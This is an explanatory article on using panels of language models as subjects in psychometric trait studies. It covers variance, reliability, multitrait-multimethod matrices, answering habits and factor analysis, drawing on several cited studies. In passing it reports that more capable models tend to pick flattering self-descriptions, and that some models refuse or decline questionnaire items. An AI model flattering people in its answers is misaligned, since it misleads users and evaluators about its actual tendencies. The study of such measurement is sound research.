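# Using many different language models as subjects for measuring psychological traits

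## Why a trait study needs subjects that differ

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Researchers give these models questionnaires and behavioral tasks, many taken from psychology, to measure tendencies such as caution, agreeableness or wordiness. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) review this work in *Large language model psychometrics*. They use psychological terms such as "personality" to mean systematic patterns in a model's output, without claiming that the model has an inner life.

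Some trait studies examine a single model in depth. Others use a panel of different models as subjects, much as a psychologist uses a group of volunteers, and check whether the models that score high on one measure also score high on another. A panel is only useful for this purpose if its members score differently.

### The models

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In post-training, developers adapt the base model to follow instructions and behave as they want, usually with a much smaller set of written examples or with human ratings of its answers. This produces an assistant, the kind of model most people use in a chatbot.

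Models from one developer that share a base model, training data or a post-training recipe form a model family. Meta's Llama 2, for instance, came in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), each available as a base model and a chat assistant. Models can also be related through distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs or probabilities of another, the teacher. The student can pick up the teacher's habits as well as its skills, even when a different company built the teacher.

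### Traits, scores and correlations

A trait is an enduring tendency, as opposed to a passing state. Researchers commonly measure traits in two ways. A self-report item is a statement about the respondent, such as "I am the life of the party", which the model rates on a scale from, say, 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A behavioral measure records what the model does in a task where the tendency can appear, such as how many borderline requests it refuses or how cautious human readers judge its replies to be. Because a model can answer the same question differently on each run, researchers average over many items and repeated runs to get the trait score.

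Variance is the average squared distance of scores from their mean. Between-model variance describes how far apart the models' average scores lie, and within-model variance how much one model's scores move over runs, prompts or settings. The correlation r between two measures x and y, taken across the models of a panel, is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the panel's means. It runs from −1 to 1. When x and y measure the same trait in two different ways, r is a cross-method correlation.

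The data in the table below are invented. Five models each receive 20 borderline requests and rate their own caution on a five-point scale. The last three columns show three possible sets of self-ratings.

| Model | Refusals out of 20 | Self-rated caution, spread out | Self-rated caution, identical | Self-rated caution, nearly identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4.1 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 4 | 3.9 |
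| C | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4.0 |
| D | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| E | 10 | 5 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Correlation with refusals | | 0.80 | undefined | −0.45 |

The spread-out ratings deviate from their mean by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the refusals deviate from theirs by −4, 0, −2, 4 and 2. The products of these deviations sum to 16, the square root in the denominator is 20, and r is 0.80. When the ratings are identical, their deviations are all zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. The refusals still range from 4 to 12, but we can't tell from these data how well the questionnaire predicts them, if at all.

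The nearly identical column is closer to what happens in practice, and it is more misleading because it does produce a correlation. That correlation, −0.45, depends entirely on a 0.2-point gap between models A and B. A second round of testing could easily swap those two scores, which would change the correlation to +0.45.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

A single correlation between two methods, even a high one, is weak evidence that both instruments measure the trait they are meant to measure. The standard tool for getting stronger evidence comes from Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). It treats every test as a "trait-method unit", whose score depends partly on the trait and partly on how the trait is measured. For example, a respondent who tends to agree with any statement will score high on every trait that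 agreement indicates. To separate trait from method, an investigator has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and examine all the correlations together.

For caution and wordiness, two traits with no obvious reason to go together, the matrix should look like this:

| | Caution, self-report | Wordiness, self-report | Caution, behavior | Wordiness, behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
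| Caution, self-report | (reliability) | | | |
| Wordiness, self-report | low | (reliability) | | |
| Caution, behavior | high | lowest | (reliability) | |
| Wordiness, behavior | lowest | high | low | (reliability) |

The cells in parentheses show how well each measure agrees with itself, for instance between two halves of the questionnaire. The two cells marked "high" show correlations between different methods of measuring the same trait, and Campbell and Fiske call them the validity diagonal. They ask first that these values be clearly above zero. Each should also exceed the correlations in its row and column between measures that share neither trait nor method. Campbell and Fiske thought this requirement almost too obvious to state until they found how often published data failed it. Each validity value should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by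 the same method. Finally, the traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method, a criterion that is informative only with three or more traits.

Real data are seldom this clean. Campbell and Fiske reprint results from Mayo, who measured the intelligence and effort of 166 people with both peer ratings and objective measures. The two measures of intelligence correlated .46 and the two measures of effort .40, which is respectable by the standards of the field. But peer-rated intelligence correlated just as strongly (.46) with the objective measure of effort, and the two peer ratings correlated .66 with each other, probably because raters who think well of a person on one trait tend to think well of them on others. The results were worse in an older study of schoolchildren, where peer ratings of courtesy correlated .74 with peer ratings of honesty but only .13 with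 courtesy as scored from a word-association test.

The methods also have to differ substantially. Campbell and Fiske put reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between maximally similar ways of measuring a trait, and validity is agreement between maximally different ones. Agreement between two extraversion questionnaires is therefore closer to reliability than agreement between a questionnaire and a record of conversations is.

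Every entry in the matrix is a correlation across subjects, so each of the four scores has to vary. If all the models in a panel give their own caution the same rating, three of the six correlations between measures can't be computed, and neither can one of the reliabilities. Campbell and Fiske worry less about subjects varying little on every trait than about subjects varying less on one trait than on another. In the second case, a trait may appear poorly measured next to another only because the subjects differed less on it.

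### Natural and induced variance

Testing one model once gives a single score per measure, which is not enough to calculate a correlation. Researchers can get more scores by testing different existing models, whose differences are natural variance. They can also induce variance by altering one model many times and treating each version as a subject. To create these versions, they can prompt the model to play different characters, further train (fine-tune) separate copies, or randomly interfere with the network itself.

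*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) created variation by changing the prompt. It combined 50 short biographies ("My favorite holiday is Halloween"), five ways of introducing the question and five ways of presenting the answer scale into 1,250 prompt profiles, and gave each model two personality inventories under every profile. It then built a separate Campbell–Fiske matrix for each of the 18 models from correlations across prompts, so the study amounts to 18 single-model studies. The two inventories agreed closely in the larger assistants and hardly at all in the base models. But both inventories were questionnaires, so their agreement is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity.

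PopulationLM, a tool by Roberts, Moore and colleagues described in *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023), uses dropout to create subjects that differ. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units. *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains that Monte Carlo dropout continues this when the finished network is in use, so that the spread of its outputs indicates how uncertain it is. Ordinarily each random pattern is used only once. Roberts and colleagues store the patterns so that they can give the same individual a series of tests. They recommend about 50 individuals, each with a tenth of the units off. When more than half the units were off, the behavioral correlations disappeared.

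Roberts and colleagues used dropout to build populations from nine older models, then repeated an experiment on typicality, people's sense that a sparrow is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. The models gave a category a higher probability after a more typical member, but the correlation over all categories was weaker in the populations than in the unaltered models. Roberts and colleagues conclude that single models tend to overstate such effects. Dropout is not guaranteed to create a given amount of variance, though. For three of the nine models, a statistical test could not distinguish the population's outputs from those of the original.

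Roberts and colleagues call the mixing of different models in one population "intuitive but flawed". Some behaviors appear only in particular models, such as those above a certain size, and a mixed population obscures them. This is a good reason not to use a mixed panel to test whether a particular model, such as BERT, shows a typicality effect. The objection is weaker against a study of whether two measures of a trait agree, because those measures are supposed to detect differences between models. What such agreement implies about any one model in the panel is a separate question.

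Natural variance is useful because no experimenter induced it. If an experimenter tells a model to play a timid person and it gives timid answers on both the questionnaire and the behavioral task, the resulting correlation may show only that the model followed one instruction twice. Induced shifts also do not always carry over from one measure to the other. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), persona prompts pushed self-rated openness toward the top of the scale with no matching link to behavior. Existing models differ because of many decisions about data, size and post-training, none of them made to bring a particular questionnaire and a particular task into line. If the two measures still rank the models alike, the agreement needs some other explanation. The trait is one possibility, but the researcher did not assign the differences at random, so anything else that varies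 along with them could produce the same ranking.

### From a handful of models to panels

The practice grew out of giving human inventories to whatever models were available. *Applying psychometrics to large language model simulated populations* describes an early case from 2022, in which Miotto and colleagues gave a 60-item personality inventory to a single OpenAI model. In *AI Psychometrics*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) later compared several models on personality, values, moral norms and beliefs about gender. They reasoned that a network trained on the writing of countless people must absorb something of those people's traits, and that each model would have its own profile. On the Big Five, the five broad dimensions used in most modern personality research, the six English-language models were "surprisingly homogeneous". All scored about equally high on agreeableness and extraversion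 and low on neuroticism, with slight differences in conscientiousness and openness. These results are a good description of the six models, but the agreeableness scores vary almost as little as the invented column of fours, so they are a poor basis for correlating agreeableness with anything else.

Later studies tested more models, and more varied ones. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) paired six base models with their post-trained versions, and *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave 22 current models 11 inventories covering 56 traits. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) had the largest of the three panels, giving 45 questionnaires to 50 models. There were many differences, even between models from the same company. On the main dimension extracted in that study, scores ranged from about −10 to 8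 across the panel, and GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 while GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34.

That one dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variance in questionnaire scores, even though the questionnaires were meant to measure quite different traits. This fits the pattern Campbell and Fiske described, in which different traits correlate highly when measured by the same method. So scores can vary widely between the models in a panel without that variance reflecting the traits named on the questionnaires.

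### Whose test is it?

Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, object to the whole enterprise of scoring models on human inventories. A heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm may display a number, they point out, but the robot has no pulse. Psychologists choose the items of a personality test, and set its scoring, by studying how answers vary in a sample of people. In the simplest model of such a test, the answer to item i is

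Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the person's true standing on the trait, αᵢ a constant for that item, εᵢ noise, and λᵢ the loading, which expresses how strongly the item responds to the trait. Comparing two groups on the test requires measurement invariance: respondents with the same ξ must have the same distribution of answers whichever group they belong to. Nobody can assume this for people and language models, and if the loadings differ, a model's "extraversion" score may have nothing to do with extraversion.

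A model can get an ordinary human score while ignoring the content of the statements entirely. Personality inventories mix statements such as "I am outgoing" with reversed ones such as "I am quiet". A model that strongly agrees with both gets 5 for the first and, after reversal, 1 for the second. Its average of 3 falls within the range of human averages on one such test, 2.89 to 3.66.

The objection is strong against claims such as "this model is more neurotic than the average adult", but weaker against comparisons among models. Sühr and colleagues allow that researchers could calibrate existing tests for models or write new ones. The underlying principle, given in Lin's *From Prompts to Constructs* (2027), is that validity belongs to a particular interpretation of a score, and changing the respondent changes what the score could mean. If the interpretation concerns only how models differ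 from one another, the evidence has to come from models, and human norms are not needed. The items should correlate with one another across the panel, and the scores should match how the same models behave.

Contreras (2026) did this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. He wrote 300 items about habits that matter in assistants, such as needless refusals and unsolicited disclaimers, and derived the scales from the answers of 25 models by 17 developers. The scales were consistent and replicated well, but they barely matched human ratings of the models' behavior. So even an instrument made for models can fail when it is validated on them. Testing many models also doesn't remove the risk that they answer without regard to the content of the items. According to *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement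 Artifact* (2026), differences between models on a human inventory come mostly from a bias toward one end of the answer scale, whereas differences between people come mostly from the trait.

Part of the objection still applies when the subjects are models. Measurement invariance can fail between two language models, as it can between models and people, particularly when developers have fine-tuned the two models to different degrees on different data. Calibration also requires a population to sample from. Sühr and colleagues counted roughly 4,500 models on one public leaderboard but noted that many of them derive from very few pre-trained models.

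## Separating stable differences between models from noise and answering habits

A researcher who gives ten models a 50-item questionnaire five times collects 2,500 answers. These vary partly because the models differ and partly because the items do. Nearly every assistant agrees more with "I try to be helpful" than with "I insult people". Answers also vary by chance, because a chatbot usually draws each word at random from the likely ones. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is, and at zero the model always takes the most probable word. Trait scores are only useful for correlations across a panel of models to the extent that they reflect differences between the models.

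### Dividing up the answers

If every model answers every item several times, the researcher can estimate how much each source contributes. The standard tool is a crossed random-effects model, a regression that writes the answer to item i by model j on run k as a sum:

yᵢⱼₖ = μ + τᵢ + βⱼ + ιᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₖ

- μ is the average of all the answers.
- τᵢ is the item effect: how far the average answer to item i lies above or below μ.
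- βⱼ is the model effect: how much higher or lower model j answers in general.
- ιᵢⱼ is the model-by-item interaction: how far model j's usual answer to item i departs from what the item effect and the model effect predict together.
- εᵢⱼₖ is the residual, the noise that changes from run to run.

Suppose the overall average is 3.0, item 12 averages 3.8 and model C averages 2.7. The item effect is +0.8 and the model effect is −0.3, so we'd expect model C to give item 12 a 3.5. If it averages 4.1 over its runs, the interaction is +0.6, and on a run where it answers 5, the residual is +0.9. The regression estimates the variance of each component. The four variances add up to the total variance, so a study can report each as a share of the total.

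### What averaging does

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of score variance that lies between groups. Here each model is a group and its members are the scores from its repeated runs. With σ²_M for the between-model variance and σ²_ε for the variance between runs of one model,

ICC = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_ε)

An ICC of 1 means each model gets the same score on every run, while different models get different scores. An ICC of 0 means the differences between models are all noise. The ICC is also the expected correlation, across models, between scores from one run and the next.

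Averaging over k runs leaves the between-model variance alone and divides the noise variance by k. Substituting σ²_ε/k into the equation and simplifying gives the Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of the average:

R_k = k · ICC / [1 + (k − 1) · ICC]

| Runs averaged | Single-run ICC of 0.10 | Single-run ICC of 0.30 | Single-run ICC of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
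| 10 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Reliability matters because noise weakens correlations. If the noise in two measures is independent, their expected observed correlation is their true correlation times the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If two measures have a true correlation of 0.80 and each has a reliability of 0.30, the observed correlation will be about 0.24. Averaging ten runs of each measure raises it to about 0.65.

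Plisiecki and colleagues gave 50 models 45 questionnaires that happened to repeat some statements, and these repeats show the effect of averaging in real data. When a model was given a statement twice in identical prompts, its two answers matched 70.5% of the time, and the paired answers correlated .550 across models. For 35 other statements that each appeared in two questionnaires, the models' averages correlated .915.

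Averaging over more runs reduces only the noise that differs between runs. Suppose a researcher always uses the same prompt, and its wording shifts some models' scores more than others. Those shifts are the same on every run, so averaging cannot remove them. As an invented example, suppose differences between models that hold across prompts contribute a variance of 0.2, the prompt-specific shifts 0.3, and run noise 0.5. After five runs, the reliability over runs is (0.2 + 0.3) / (0.5 + 0.1), or 0.83, which looks high. But only 0.2 / 0.6, a third of the variance, would carry over to another prompt, and even with unlimited runs that share would never exceed 0.40. Running five different prompts once each takes the same number of runs and raises the share to 0.56.

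Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, found a similar gap in measurements of preferences. The study asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and loss of memory, using five question formats with five repeats. Three models had to be dropped from the analysis. Among the rest, 87.6% of the model-specific variance changed with the format. Hung projected that doubling the repeats would raise the reliability of a model's preference profile across formats from .348 to only .378, while doubling the formats would raise it to .516. Although preferences are not traits, a trait study also has to choose whether to use its queries on more repeats or more formats.

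*Measured or Real?* (2026) gave 15 models a multiple-choice test under 32 prompt configurations, which varied the wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. Estimates of how difficult each question was for a given model had a reliability of at most .65 when they came from a single configuration. When the estimates were averaged over all 32, their reliability was at least .85 for every model that did better than guessing.

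Perfect repeatability can be a warning sign. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a language model graded 20 responses twice and gave identical scores. The reliability was 1.000, but a terrible judge that repeated its scores would also have got 1.000. A researcher can get the same uninformative result by setting the temperature to zero and repeating the question.

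### General tendencies and idiosyncratic ratings

The most thorough decomposition so far used single words instead of questionnaire items. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, asked ten open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) to rate over 100,000 words on 14 scales from earlier studies of people. The scales included how exciting, concrete, masculine or feminine, and relevant to morality a word is. They collected about 74.9 million ratings over five runs at a temperature of 1, then fitted the equation above to each scale separately.

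They call the item effect "Trait", because it reflects what all the models agree on about a word, and the model effect "Bias". A trait usually belongs to the respondent, so "item effect" and "model effect" are safer names here.

On average, the item effect accounted for 32.1% of the variance, which reflects the models' broad agreement on which words are concrete or pleasant. The model-by-item interaction, which Kriegmair and Wulff call idiosyncrasy, accounted for 16.9%, and model effects and run noise made up the remaining half. Idiosyncrasy ranged from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for masculinity and femininity. Model effects were especially large for morality ratings, because some models rated words in general as more relevant to morality than other models did.

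The 16.9% is separate from a general tendency to rate high or low. Suppose two models rate words for moral relevance from 1 to 7. If the first rates every word one point higher than the second, the whole difference is a model effect, and subtracting one point from the first model's ratings makes the two sets identical. But if their averages are equal and the first gives "tax" a 6 and "prayer" a 3 while the second does the opposite, adding or subtracting a constant can't make their ratings match, because the models disagree about which word is more morally relevant.

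Two checks suggest that this disagreement is more than a statistical artifact. Kriegmair and Wulff simulated each data set 100 times with no interaction built in, and the regression never attributed more than 0.033% of the variance to an interaction. They then predicted each model's idiosyncratic ratings on one scale from idiosyncratic ratings on the other 13. On average, a model's own ratings predicted them 1.74 to 3.43 times as well as other models' ratings did.

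The models therefore differ in stable ways that no general answering tendency can explain. But a model's idiosyncratic word ratings are not a trait, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether they predict anything the model does in use. Each scale also had one fixed set of instructions, so part of the idiosyncrasy could come from that wording. Trait studies face a practical difficulty too, because averaging over n items divides the interaction variance by n. Averaging over a long questionnaire therefore removes most of what Kriegmair and Wulff regard as individuality and keeps the model effect, which they regard as bias.

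### Nine models on seven questionnaires

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models seven ordinary questionnaires. These had 157 items in all and measured 20 separate dimensions, covering personality, moral values, thinking style, cruelty and attitudes to social hierarchy. Each model completed the full set five times in English and five times in Chinese, for a total of 90 complete administrations.

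For each dimension, Shao and colleagues compared the differences between models with the variation left over between runs. The models differed detectably on 19 of the 20 dimensions, and on 18 when the method used only the rank order of the scores. This is strong evidence that these nine models differ. However, the 90 administrations come from only nine models, with ten administrations each, so a correlation between two dimensions across models has a sample size of nine, or effectively fewer if some of the nine are related. They also mapped the correlations among the dimensions using all 90 rows, which mixes differences between models with shifts between languages and between runs.

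The nine models shared a broadly prosocial profile. They scored high on openness, emotional stability, conscientiousness, fairness and agreeableness, and low on cruelty, dominance and the readiness to excuse wrongdoing. But they still differed in degree. Dominance was among the lowest scores on average, but it separated the models best, largely because Kimi-K2 scored well above the rest.

Models from the same developer did not always give similar answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly overlapping profiles and were the closest pair in the panel. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini were fairly close. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite differed clearly, including in conscientiousness, emotional stability and several moral dimensions.

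Repeated runs of the same model were much more alike than runs of different models. A classifier trained on four of the five repeats correctly identified which model produced the fifth about 81–83% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Shao and colleagues also report high intraclass correlations (ICCs), but they calculate them within a single model, treating items as the groups. A high ICC of this kind means that a model gives roughly the same answer each time it sees the same item. The ICC would be just as high if all nine models gave identical answers, and the panel would then be useless for calculating correlations across models.

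### Unanswered items

A table of models by items usually has missing entries. In the Shao study, 13.32% of the items had no usable answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest share (37.81%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the lowest (1.94%), although the related Gemini 2.5 Flash had 16.84%.

These gaps depended on the content of the items. The models left 35.56% of items unanswered on one of the two extraversion scales, which covers traits such as feeling at ease at parties, and 27.44% on emotional stability. The rate was below 3.4% for cruelty, dominance and the readiness to excuse wrongdoing, where models readily rejected statements such as enjoying hurting people. The rate also varied by language, with Kimi-K2 leaving 34.06% unanswered in English and 6.45% in Chinese. The classifier could identify models from the pattern of gaps alone 67–78% of the time.

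The gaps are partly a result of the procedure. The prompt told the models to answer "N/A" where a statement had no stable counterpart in an AI, so some models may have followed that instruction more strictly than others. But Shao and colleagues also asked up to five times and kept the first usable answer, which hides a good deal of reluctance. If a model has an 80% chance of declining an item on each independent attempt, the chance that it declines all five times is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the item is counted as answered about two times in three.

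The identity a prompt assigns to the model also affects how many answers are missing. In the 50-model study, 5,113 of 72,150 answers were missing when the prompt didn't specify who was responding. The number fell to 2,264 when Plisiecki and colleagues asked the models to answer as a typical human.

The usual ways of handling missing answers can all distort the results when the gaps depend on the model and the item. Shao and colleagues averaged the items each model answered, so two models' extraversion scores can rest on different statements. Plisiecki and colleagues replaced missing questionnaire scores with the panel average. For one questionnaire about coping with stress, 48 of the 50 scores were missing, so the completed data contained almost no real differences between models on that questionnaire. Hung dropped the models with too many gaps, including Claude Opus 4.8, which had refused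 18.4% of the questions. In a study of caution, dropping models that refuse could remove those with the highest scores. It is safer to record unanswered items as a separate measure alongside the scores, as Shao and colleagues did.

### Habits that look like traits

Even a complete table can mislead if models have answering habits. The best-known habit in people is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. Reversed items guard against it because someone who is neurotic should agree with the forward item "I worry about things" and disagree with the reversed item "I keep my cool", whereas someone who agrees with everything will agree with both.

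Take two invented models on a five-point scale with its midpoint at 3. The answers in the table are raw, before any reversal.

| Model | Average on forward items | Average on reversed items | Estimated trait | Estimated habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.2 | +1.0 |
| Q | 2.2 | 1.8 | 3.2 | −1.0 |

The trait estimate is the midpoint plus half the difference between the forward-item and reversed-item averages. The habit estimate is half the sum of those averages minus the midpoint. The models differ by two points on neuroticism if only forward items are counted, and the same gap would appear in every repeated run. But their trait estimates are the same when reversed items are included, so the entire gap is due to answering habits.

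A questionnaire with equal numbers of forward and reversed items separates the trait from the answering habit. In the equation at the start of this section, the habit is a model effect because it raises or lowers all of a model's raw answers. The trait is an interaction because it moves answers to forward and reversed items in opposite directions. If all the items are forward, the trait and the habit are both included in the model effect, and no number of runs can separate them.

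*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* applied this logic to 56 models and about 21,000 people who had taken the same 300-item personality inventory. Among the people, averages on forward and reversed items correlated between −.69 and −.82, depending on the trait, as expected if the trait drives the answers. Among the models, the correlations were positive, from +.61 to +.81. If ρ is this correlation, answering habits account for (1 + ρ)/2 of the stable differences between respondents, or 81–90% for the models and 9–16% for the people.

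Some models leaned toward the high end of the scale and others toward the low end, so the habit was not strictly acquiescence. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found a different departure from the human tendency to agree. He asked five models questions about legal texts, first as a choice between two labels ("valid" or "void") and then as yes-or-no questions. In English, the models shifted toward "no". Four of the five did so even when he asked whether they disagreed, where "no" means agreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern, and legal texts differ greatly from personality items, so the preference for "no" may not carry over to questionnaires.

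These habits are stable, so they can inflate reliability statistics. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of how well a scale's items correlate with one another, is the Spearman–Brown formula with the number of items in place of runs and the average correlation between items in place of the ICC. In the 56-model study, alpha was between .85 and .96 on scales with few or no reversed items, but fell to around zero or below on balanced scales. Across 29 scales and tasks, the proportion of reversed items correlated −.95 with the average correlation between items, so the apparent reliability came almost entirely from the questionnaire's layout. Behavioral tasks, such as choosing between lotteries labelled A and B, had the same problem if the risky option always had the same label.

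Balanced items don't reveal every answering habit, either. A model that always picks the flattering answer will agree with "I am kind" and disagree with "I am cruel", just as a kind respondent would. More capable models have a stronger tendency to pick flattering answers.

The language of the test can also produce repeatable differences. Shao and colleagues found that models generally scored higher on respect for authority, loyalty and dominance in Chinese, and higher on fairness and agreeableness in English. The shift ranged from small in GPT-5.4 to considerable in Kimi-K2, so the same models can rank differently in the two languages, no matter how often the researcher repeats the tests. Rewording the instructions also changed some models' scores more than others', but that comparison is less clear because the two versions ran about two months apart and the developers may have updated the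 models in between.

### Repeatable scores and their meaning

A trait score has to be repeatable, since a score that is mostly noise can't correlate well with anything. But repeatability doesn't establish what the score means. A general answering habit, a reaction to one prompt or a language effect can give a model nearly the same score on every run. Scores from two questionnaires with the same flaw will also agree.

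Human respondents can answer a questionnaire consistently even when its items have no meaning. Arias, Ponce and colleagues (2020), in *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, discuss experiments by Andrew Maul, who replaced "intelligence" in an established questionnaire with the made-up word "gavagai". People rated statements about how far they could change their gavagai, and alpha was .91. It was .96 for statements in meaningless mock Latin, and also .96 when the items had only a number and no text.

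When Arias and colleagues repeated the gavagai test, 81.3% of participants said they had given the word their own meaning, which means many of the answers were based on a meaning, though not the same one for everyone. In a second test with invented adjectives, a standard analysis fitted the data almost perfectly as a single trait, but the participants fell into three groups: those who stuck to the middle of the scale, those who disagreed throughout and those who answered more or less at random.

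Language models will also rate nonsense. Plisiecki and colleagues included the nonsense "gavagai" questionnaire in their battery, and 45 of the 50 models answered all eight items. To find out what a repeatable score measures, researchers need evidence from outside the questionnaire, such as data on how the same models behave. Contreras collected such data for his panel of 25 models.

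## What twenty-five models can support

The current version of the 25-model study mentioned earlier is *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior* (Contreras, 2026). Contreras used a panel of models as a sample at every stage, from finding the traits to comparing them with behavior.

Of the 25 models, four came from OpenAI, three each from Anthropic and Google, two from DeepSeek, and one each from 13 other companies. The 300 items cover 12 tendencies that earlier research had reported in assistants. Each tendency has 20 statements to rate from 1 to 5, about half of them reverse-scored, and five short scenarios with four possible replies each. The statements avoid words like "enjoy" that imply feelings. Every model answered every item 30 times at a temperature of 1, in a new conversation each time. Every model refused less than 0.1% of the time, whereas refusals left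 large gaps in Shao's nine-model study.

### From 240 statements to five factors

The scenarios use a different answer format, so Contreras analyzed only the 240 statements. These form 28,680 pairs, and each pair has its own correlation. Factor analysis tries to account for all of these correlations with a few unobserved variables, called factors. It writes the standardized answer of model i to statement j as

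zᵢⱼ = λⱼ₁fᵢ₁ + λⱼ₂fᵢ₂ + … + λⱼₖfᵢₖ + uᵢⱼ

where fᵢ₁ is the model's position on the first factor, λⱼ₁ is the statement's loading on that factor, and uᵢⱼ is whatever is peculiar to the statement. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) gives the same idea in matrix form, with language models as the rows of the data: R = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ. R holds the correlations between items, Λ the loadings, and Ψ the variance peculiar to each item. If two statements load .8 and .7 on one factor and share nothing else, they should correlate .8 × .7 = .56.

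Many sets of loadings reproduce the correlations equally well, so the analyst rotates the factors until most statements load strongly on one factor and weakly on the rest. Contreras chose names for the factors afterwards by reading the statements.

He also had to decide how many factors to keep. A common rule is parallel analysis, which compares the real data with tables of random numbers of the same size. It keeps only factors whose eigenvalues, which measure how much variance each factor captures, exceed those from the random tables. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that the random eigenvalues estimate how much apparent structure sampling error alone would create. With few models, sampling error creates a lot of it. In a table of pure noise with 25 rows and 240 columns, the largest factor accounts for about 7% of the variance, compared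 with 0.4% in an unlimited sample.

Before collecting data, Contreras had named parallel analysis as his main rule for choosing the number of factors. It suggested 19, most of them with three or fewer strongly loading statements. He kept five instead, because the eigenvalues levelled off there, the factors made sense to him, and they were similar in both halves of the runs. A sixth factor was less stable and harder to interpret. Five is a reasonable choice, but because agreement between the halves helped him choose it, that agreement is weaker evidence for the five factors.

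He then kept the 100 statements that loaded clearly on a single factor.

| Factor | Statements | Alpha | A high score is meant to indicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | .972 | adapting to the user and engaging with the request |
| Deference | 26 | .974 | accepting the user's framing and withholding judgment |
| Guardedness | 16 | .936 | caution and a readiness to refuse |
| Boldness | 10 | .930 | originality and confidence |
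| Verbosity | 19 | .940 | unrequested preambles, caveats and offers of help |

The alphas are very high, but the scoring key is a reason to distrust them. Although Contreras wrote a balanced set of statements, the factor analysis regrouped them, and all the statements within each final scale are scored in the same direction. A model raises its responsiveness and deference scores only by disagreeing with statements, and its other three scores only by agreeing. One responsiveness statement describes treating instructions as a starting point, and another describes following them exactly as stated. These are nearly opposites, yet disagreeing with either one raises a model's responsiveness score.

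A general habit of agreeing or disagreeing would therefore affect all five scores, making responsiveness and deference correlate positively with each other and negatively with the other three. The three largest correlations between the scales have those signs: .43 for responsiveness with deference, −.63 for responsiveness with boldness, and −.64 for deference with guardedness. The remaining correlations are weak (.28 or less in size), so one habit can't be the whole explanation. Contreras warns that a tendency to agree may inflate the consistency of the scales, and treats boldness and verbosity as scales without reversed items. Judging by the scoring key, the same caution seems to apply to all five scales.

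### Many answers, few subjects

Contreras collected 258,097 answers, including those to an added 44-item Big Five inventory. A correlation across models still has only 25 pairs of scores, one per model. More runs make those scores more accurate but don't add pairs.

Additional runs add little accuracy here. Average scores from runs 1–15 correlated with those from runs 16–30 at .965 to .994, depending on the factor. For deference, the least stable factor, even an unlimited number of runs could raise the largest observable correlation by less than 2%.

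Treating each run as a subject would give a sample of 750 and make the results look more precise than they are. Contreras avoided this when comparing self-report with behavior by first averaging each model's runs. In the main factor analysis, he kept the runs as separate rows but weighted them so that each model counted once. Weighting keeps models with more usable runs from having more influence, but the rows still describe the same 25 models.

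A small panel is a particular problem for factor analysis, which requires estimating many correlations. If 240 statements were unrelated, about 1,400 of their 28,680 pairs would still correlate beyond ±.40 by chance in a panel of 25 models, and the factor analysis would include those correlations. Plisiecki and colleagues had a more extreme form of this problem. Before analyzing a questionnaire, they dropped any model with a missing answer, and their procedure required only two models with complete answers. They warn that loadings from their smaller samples are particularly uncertain.

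### Testing the factors

To check whether a factor from one analysis reappears in another, researchers compare its loadings using Tucker's congruence coefficient:

φ = Σ xⱼyⱼ / √(Σ xⱼ² · Σ yⱼ²)

Here xⱼ and yⱼ are the loadings of statement j in the two analyses. The formula is the same as for an ordinary correlation except that it doesn't subtract the means. If three statements load .8, .7 and .1 in one analysis and .7, .8 and .2 in the other, φ is .99. Researchers usually take a φ of .95 or more to mean that the two factors are the same, and .85 to .94 to mean that they are fairly similar.

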